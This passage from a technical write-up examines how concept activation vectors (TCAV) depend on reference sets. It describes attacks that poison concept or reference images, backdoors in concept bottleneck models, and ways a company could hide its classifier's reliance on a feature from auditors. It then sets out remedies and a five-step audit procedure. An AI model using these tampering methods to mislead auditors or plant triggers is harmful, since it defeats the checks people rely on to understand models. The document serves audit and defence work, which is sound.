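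Several other attacks on concept bottleneck models use the concepts to change the prediction. *CAT* (2024) plants a backdoor by altering the training data, preferably with trigger concepts that normally have little weight in the prediction. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) describes the goal as a model that works normally on clean concepts but predicts the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates the smallest change in the concept values that makes a bird classifier choose another species. The explanation may still accurately describe the resulting wrong decision, unlike in an attack on TCAV, which makes the explanation false without changing the decision.

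### Access, visibility and evidence

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | What an auditor could notice | Effects shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept images | A few dozen images and a similar network | Pixel changes of at most 3 per cent, detectable by comparison with the original files | Lower magnitude scores for stripes; "dotted" raised from 0.52 to 0.96 for zebras |
| Reference images | The sample or its source | An unusual source or a biased sample | Biased sampling shown for SHAP, not for CAVs |
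| Images to be explained | The class pictures, or their selection | Small pixel changes or missing cases | Altered concept predictions with the same class; no targeted change in a TCAV score |
| Model | Its weights or training data | Possibly nothing in the outputs | Altered feature visualisations, circuits, SHAP and LIME; no published result for TCAV |
| The vector itself | Control over what the company publishes | Missing examples, or a vector that others cannot reproduce | Shifted sensitivity scores for three classes |

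Token pushing is the best documented of these attacks and requires the fewest altered images. For a difference-of-means CAV, moving the concept mean has the same effect as moving the reference mean equally far in the opposite direction. In Brown and Kvinge's design, an attacker would have to alter 3,500 reference images to match the effect of altering 40 concept images, because each run uses a new reference set but the same concept examples.

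This advantage disappears if the attacker can choose the source of the reference images, because the attacker then has no files to alter.

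## Checks and procedures that reduce the dependence

Most published remedies for unstable CAVs reduce the variation between random draws. Few address an unsuitable source of reference images, and even fewer address an attacker.

Martin showed how much steadier TCAV scores can become without a new method. He tested the concept "striped" for the zebra class in mixed9, a late layer of the image classifier Inception v3, using ten reference sets and ten random splits of the images for each set.

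| Procedure | Mean TCAV score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One SVM, 50 reference images | 0.48 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 SVMs, same images | 0.45 | 0.166 |
| Difference of means, 50 reference images | 0.56 | 0.085 |
| Difference of means, 500 reference images | 0.56 | 0.042 |

The 100 SVMs differed only in their random seeds, so averaging them removed only the randomness of the training algorithm. All the changes together reduced the standard deviation to about a seventh of its original value. But every reference image came from ImageNet's validation set, so the changes address only sampling noise, and reference images from another source could still change the stable score of 0.56.

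### Adversarial TCAV

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) judged CAVs by how well they retrieve images. They sorted test images from 20 ImageNet classes by sensitivity and measured recall, the share of relevant images retrieved. For the concept "tail" in the network VGG16, recall of cat images ranged from 18 to 86 per cent over 50 random seeds.

Their method first changes each concept and reference input x slightly:

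x_new = x + ε sign(∇h_k(x))

Here k is the class the network predicts for x, and ε is a small step. The change raises the output for that class. The network usually predicts different classes for concept and reference inputs, so their activations move apart.

An optional second step, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, removes from each reference activation its component in the span of the concept activations. The classifier then trains on samples from what remains. In both versions, the final CAV is an average over ten classifiers. The table gives the mean recall in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

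| Network and concept | Ordinary CAV | Perturbed inputs | Perturbed and orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, fins | 18 (11.1) | 77 (3.4) | 80 (3.5) |
| VGG16, tail | 52 (20.9) | 81 (6.4) | 67 (12.9) |
| ResNet18, fins | 44 (19.3) | 62 (6.0) | 67 (12.3) |
| ResNet18, fur | 56 (17.9) | 72 (4.6) | 77 (8.1) |
| AlexNet, fins | 37 (22.2) | 65 (11.0) | 66 (7.6) |

The paper's abstract attributes the drop in standard deviation from 20.9 to 6.4 to Gram–Schmidt, but its results show that drop for the version without Gram–Schmidt. Orthogonalising made recall vary more in three of these five cases and less in one.

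Averaging may explain most of the gain in steadiness. The mean of ten independent runs has a standard deviation about 3.2 times smaller than that of a single run. The improvement from perturbed inputs was 3.2- or 3.3-fold in the first three rows, and the paper mentions no averaging for the ordinary CAV.

Another explanation for the higher recall is that the perturbation pushes each concept picture towards the class the network already assigns to it. If the network classifies pictures of fins as sharks, the CAV moves towards "shark" and finds more sharks, whether or not it represents fins any better. The perturbation may also inflate the TCAV score, because at the last layer before a linear output, raising the shark output of the concept pictures directly raises the sensitivity.

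Soni and colleagues varied the random seed but not the source of the reference inputs, so their results concern sampling noise. They also found that adversarially altered test images stayed closer to their version of the CAV than to an ordinary one. This offers some protection against tampering with the images to be explained, but not against tampering with the reference set.

What orthogonalising does to the dependence on the source is easiest to see for a difference of means. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the concept activations. Each reference activation r becomes r − Pr, so

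w = μ_C − (μ_R − Pμ_R)

Orthogonalising removes the dependence on the reference only inside that space, where w equals μ_C. This amounts to using zero as the reference, which is an arbitrary choice. Outside that space, w still contains the full reference mean.

In the toy example, suppose that all the concept activations lie along their mean, (5, 4). After orthogonalising, the reference source with mean (1, 1) gives the CAV (5.1, 3.9) and a TCAV score of 0.8, the same score as before. The source with mean (8, 0) gives the CAV (1.9, 7.9) and a score of 0.6, up from 0.2. The angle between the two CAVs falls from 90 to 39 degrees, so the choice of source still affects the result, but less than before.

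### Robust CAV and stricter tests

The Robust CAV method of Pfau and colleagues leaves the vector alone and changes how the user measures sensitivity. It replaces the derivative with a step of fixed length α, usually 10:

S(x) = p_k(a + αw/‖w‖) − p_k(a)

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Unlike the derivative, this difference also reflects how the later layers bend the output.

To obtain a ground truth, Pfau and colleagues changed one property of an image and recorded how much the prediction changed. In microscope slides of lymph nodes, they changed the contrast by 3 per cent. Robust CAV then put 92 per cent of image pairs in the right order of sensitivity, against 45 per cent for TCAV. For textures on pictures of clothing, the figures were 64 and 53 per cent, with 50 expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the finite step describes individual images better, but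 it doesn't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction.

The method also replaces the t-test with a permutation test. With the finite step, the apparent false-positive rate for the pair of texture and great white shark was 93 per cent using a t-test and 13 per cent using a permutation test. Correcting for the number of tests reduced it to zero.

The stricter test protects against meaningless directions that happen to score high. Like the t-test, it checks only whether the labels "concept" and "reference" carry information, so it cannot detect an unsuitable reference source or an attacker's reference set.

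Martin found another kind of false positive in the layer mixed10, where replacing the zebra pictures with noise left the TCAV score for "striped" unchanged. Counting only sensitivities above 0.05 excluded nearly all the noise images without lowering the score for real zebras. Martin suggests setting the threshold two standard deviations above the mean sensitivity to random vectors.

Pfau and colleagues also recommend that each class contribute the same number of images to every concept, because the other concepts serve as the reference set. If the "red" and "blue" sets contain equally many aprons, a difference in apron counts cannot cause the vector from blue to red to encode "apron".

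### Matched reference sets

Full matching extends this balance to everything except the concept. Each striped picture gets a partner that shows the same thing without stripes. This is the most direct remedy for an unsuitable reference distribution, and it also reduces sampling noise. If Σ_CR is the covariance between the activations of the two partners, the difference of means over n pairs has covariance

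Cov(w) = (Σ_C + Σ_R − Σ_CR − Σ_CRᵀ)/n

The independent sets assumed earlier lack the two negative terms. With 50 pairs, a variance of 4 per unit in each group and a correlation of 0.9 between partners, matching reduces the variance per coordinate from 0.16 to 0.016. Collecting ten times as many images of both kinds without matching would give the same reduction.

Partners are hard to obtain. Pfau and colleagues note that a user normally has no altered copies of the images. Changing the contrast is easy, but replacing a texture requires knowing which pixels belong to the object. They criticise earlier datasets that pasted objects onto backgrounds, because the results were unrealistic. Whatever makes a partner unrealistic can also affect the vector.

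For text, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses two kinds of approximate pair. For the first, people edit a sentence to change a single concept. For the second, a program looks for an existing sentence that differs from the original in only one concept label. The second is much cheaper, but it matches only the labeled concepts, so the sentences may still differ in length or style. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which builds pairs for contrasts such as truth and falsity, also warns that more than one concept may change within a pair.

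A program can also match examples by similarity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs handwritten digits by finding the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance between their activations. Exact partners are rare because a written 2 and a written 3 nearly always differ in stroke width or style too.

Pairing concept and non-concept examples one-to-one doesn't change a difference-of-means CAV if both sets stay the same, because the average difference is the same for every pairing. Matching helps only if the user selects the non-concept examples from a larger pool. But selecting them by distance in the layer under test favours unstriped pictures whose activations resemble those of striped ones, such as pictures of ribbed fabric, and this removes part of the concept from the contrast. Matching by labels or by another network's activations is safer.

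A badly matched pair can be harder to notice than a random reference set. If an image editor removes the stripes from a picture but blurs the area where they were, the CAV encodes "sharp" as well as "striped", even though the pair still looks well matched. Running both pictures through the same editor reduces this risk. Matching also gives an attacker less freedom, because each concept picture largely determines its partner. However, the edited copies could still carry small adversarial changes.

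Even ideal pairs may not yield one good vector. Pfau and colleagues tested how well a single direction reproduces the differences in activations between the two examples in each pair. On their measure, the direction was up to 84 per cent accurate for contrast but never more than 44 per cent for textures.

### Boundaries and regions

Walker's concept boundary vectors use only examples near the border between two named concepts. The algorithm finds activations of one concept that are nearest to activations of the other and scales the difference within each pair to length one. It then searches for the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences. The optimum points in the direction of their average, so the method resembles a difference of means over border pairs.

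In a small network trained on handwritten digits, moving activations along these vectors almost always raised the output for the target digit more than moving them along CAVs did. Turning a 0 into a 2 also took a smaller change along these vectors than along CAVs.

The second concept serves as the reference set, so the user has to state what the first is being compared with. That makes the score easier to interpret but no less dependent on the choice of reference set. The vector may also be more vulnerable to noise and tampering because it relies on few examples. Walker found that the number of border pairs fell in the later layers of a vision transformer. An attacker could plant a reference image very close to the concept activations, where it would probably enter several pairs, whereas in a difference of means over 50 images it would have a weight of only 2 per cent.

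Concept activation regions drop the single direction altogether. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, define the density of a concept at an activation a as

ρ(a) = (1/n) Σ κ(a, c_i) − (1/n) Σ κ(a, r_i)

where c_i are the concept activations, r_i the reference activations, and the kernel κ measures how close two activations are. In practice, a support vector classifier with a curved boundary marks out the region where the concept prevails. The class score, called TCAR, is the share of the class's activations that lie inside this region.

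Concept activation regions still depend on the reference set as much as CAVs do. If the kernel κ is the ordinary inner product, the density becomes a · (μ_C − μ_R), the projection onto a difference-of-means CAV. With a Gaussian kernel, each reference example mainly affects the density nearby. If the reference set consists of images of static, most photographs probably lie closer to the concept examples, so many classes could get a high TCAR score for "striped".

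Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's images that people had labelled as showing the concept. On bird photographs, the correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours TCAR, because a TCAV score measures whether the class output responds to a concept, not how often the concept appears.

The robustness tests altered the images to be explained. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.90 when all the digit images were adversarial, and from 0.86 to 0.82 when the birds had new backgrounds. No test changed the source of the reference set. In a small experiment on film reviews, the concept examples were sentences with positive adjectives and the reference examples were lines from poems. The classifier was 87 per cent accurate on held-out sentences, but it may have partly learned to recognise verse.

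With a suitable kernel, rotating the latent space or moving its zero point does not change the regions. Multiplying one unit's activations by three does change the distances, so the rescaling attack on a network's units could still work.

### A reporting procedure

None of these methods makes the reference set irrelevant, so a reader needs to know what it was and how much it mattered. An audit can provide this in five steps:

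1. **Publish the reference set.** The report names the source, the sampling rule and the exclusions, and provides the files. It does the same for the concept and class images, and it states the layer, the estimator and the penalty.
2. **Fix the choice before computing scores.** The company publishes a checksum (a short code that changes if a file does) for every image in the pool. Only then does the auditor pick the random seed for the draw.
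3. **Use several reference distributions.** Random photographs, other patterns and matched partners answer different questions. Each source needs repeated draws, as in multi-run TCAV.
4. **Report similarities and score ranges.** If c_AB is the average cosine similarity between CAVs from sources A and B, and c_AA and c_BB are the averages between draws from one source, then c_AB/√(c_AA c_BB) estimates the similarity without the sampling noise.
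5. **Test on held-out negatives from another source.** A low AUC shows that the CAV has learned something peculiar to its own reference set. A high one does not prove that the direction is right.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend two further checks: computing CAVs in several layers, and verifying that related concepts have the expected similarities.

### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a company says its wildlife classifier recognises zebras by their stripes and reports a TCAV score of 0.92. An auditor computes difference-of-means CAVs with 30 draws from each of three sources. The numbers here are invented.

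| Reference source | Mean score (range) | Similarity between draws | AUC, same source | AUC, another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs without zebras | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.62 (other patterns) |
| Dotted and zigzagged patterns | 0.41 (0.30–0.52) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 (random photographs) |
| Same pictures with plain surfaces | 0.71 (0.62–0.80) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 (other patterns) |

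The CAVs from random photographs and from other patterns have an average similarity of 0.35. Correcting for noise raises this only to 0.38, so using more images would not make them much more similar. The AUC of 0.62 suggests that they differ because the CAV from random photographs mostly separates patterned close-ups from ordinary scenes and hardly distinguishes stripes from dots.

The company's 0.92 is reproducible, but its claim is too broad. Stripes raise the zebra output for most zebra pictures when compared with random photographs or plain surfaces, but not when compared with other patterns. The network may therefore respond to patterns in general.

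Now suppose the company wants to hide its classifier's reliance on stripes and reports 0.18, naming random photographs as the reference.

| What the company did | Exposed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented the vector | Yes | The published images give a different one |
| Secretly selected suitable photographs | Usually | Fresh draws give 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Altered the striped pictures | Not by changing the reference | Every source uses the same altered pictures |
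| Selected the zebra pictures | Not by changing the reference | Every CAV meets the same selected pictures |
| Rescaled units to mislead a classifier-based CAV | Yes | The difference of means gives another score |
| Retrained the network on the known striped pictures | Probably not | The published files are genuine |

The range of scores can reveal a biased selection of non-concept examples that cosine similarity misses. Rotating the vector by 6 degrees can be enough to reverse a score, but it would lower the vector's similarity to those from honest draws only from 0.90 to about 0.895. The auditor also needs independent access to the source of the examples. If the company owns the only suitable photographs, it can remove the unfavorable ones before publishing the checksums, and every later draw will agree with its result.

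If a company openly declares an unusual source of non-concept examples, such as Gaussian noise, the other sources would give different scores, which shows that the conclusion depends on the reference. No statistical test can establish which contrast is right, so the auditor has to judge that from the company's claim.

The auditor can catch altered striped pictures by comparing them with the original files. A second collection of striped pictures, unknown to the company until the audit, would also help against a retrained network. The zebra pictures need to be chosen the same way as the reference set, by a random draw from a published pool after the company has committed to that pool.
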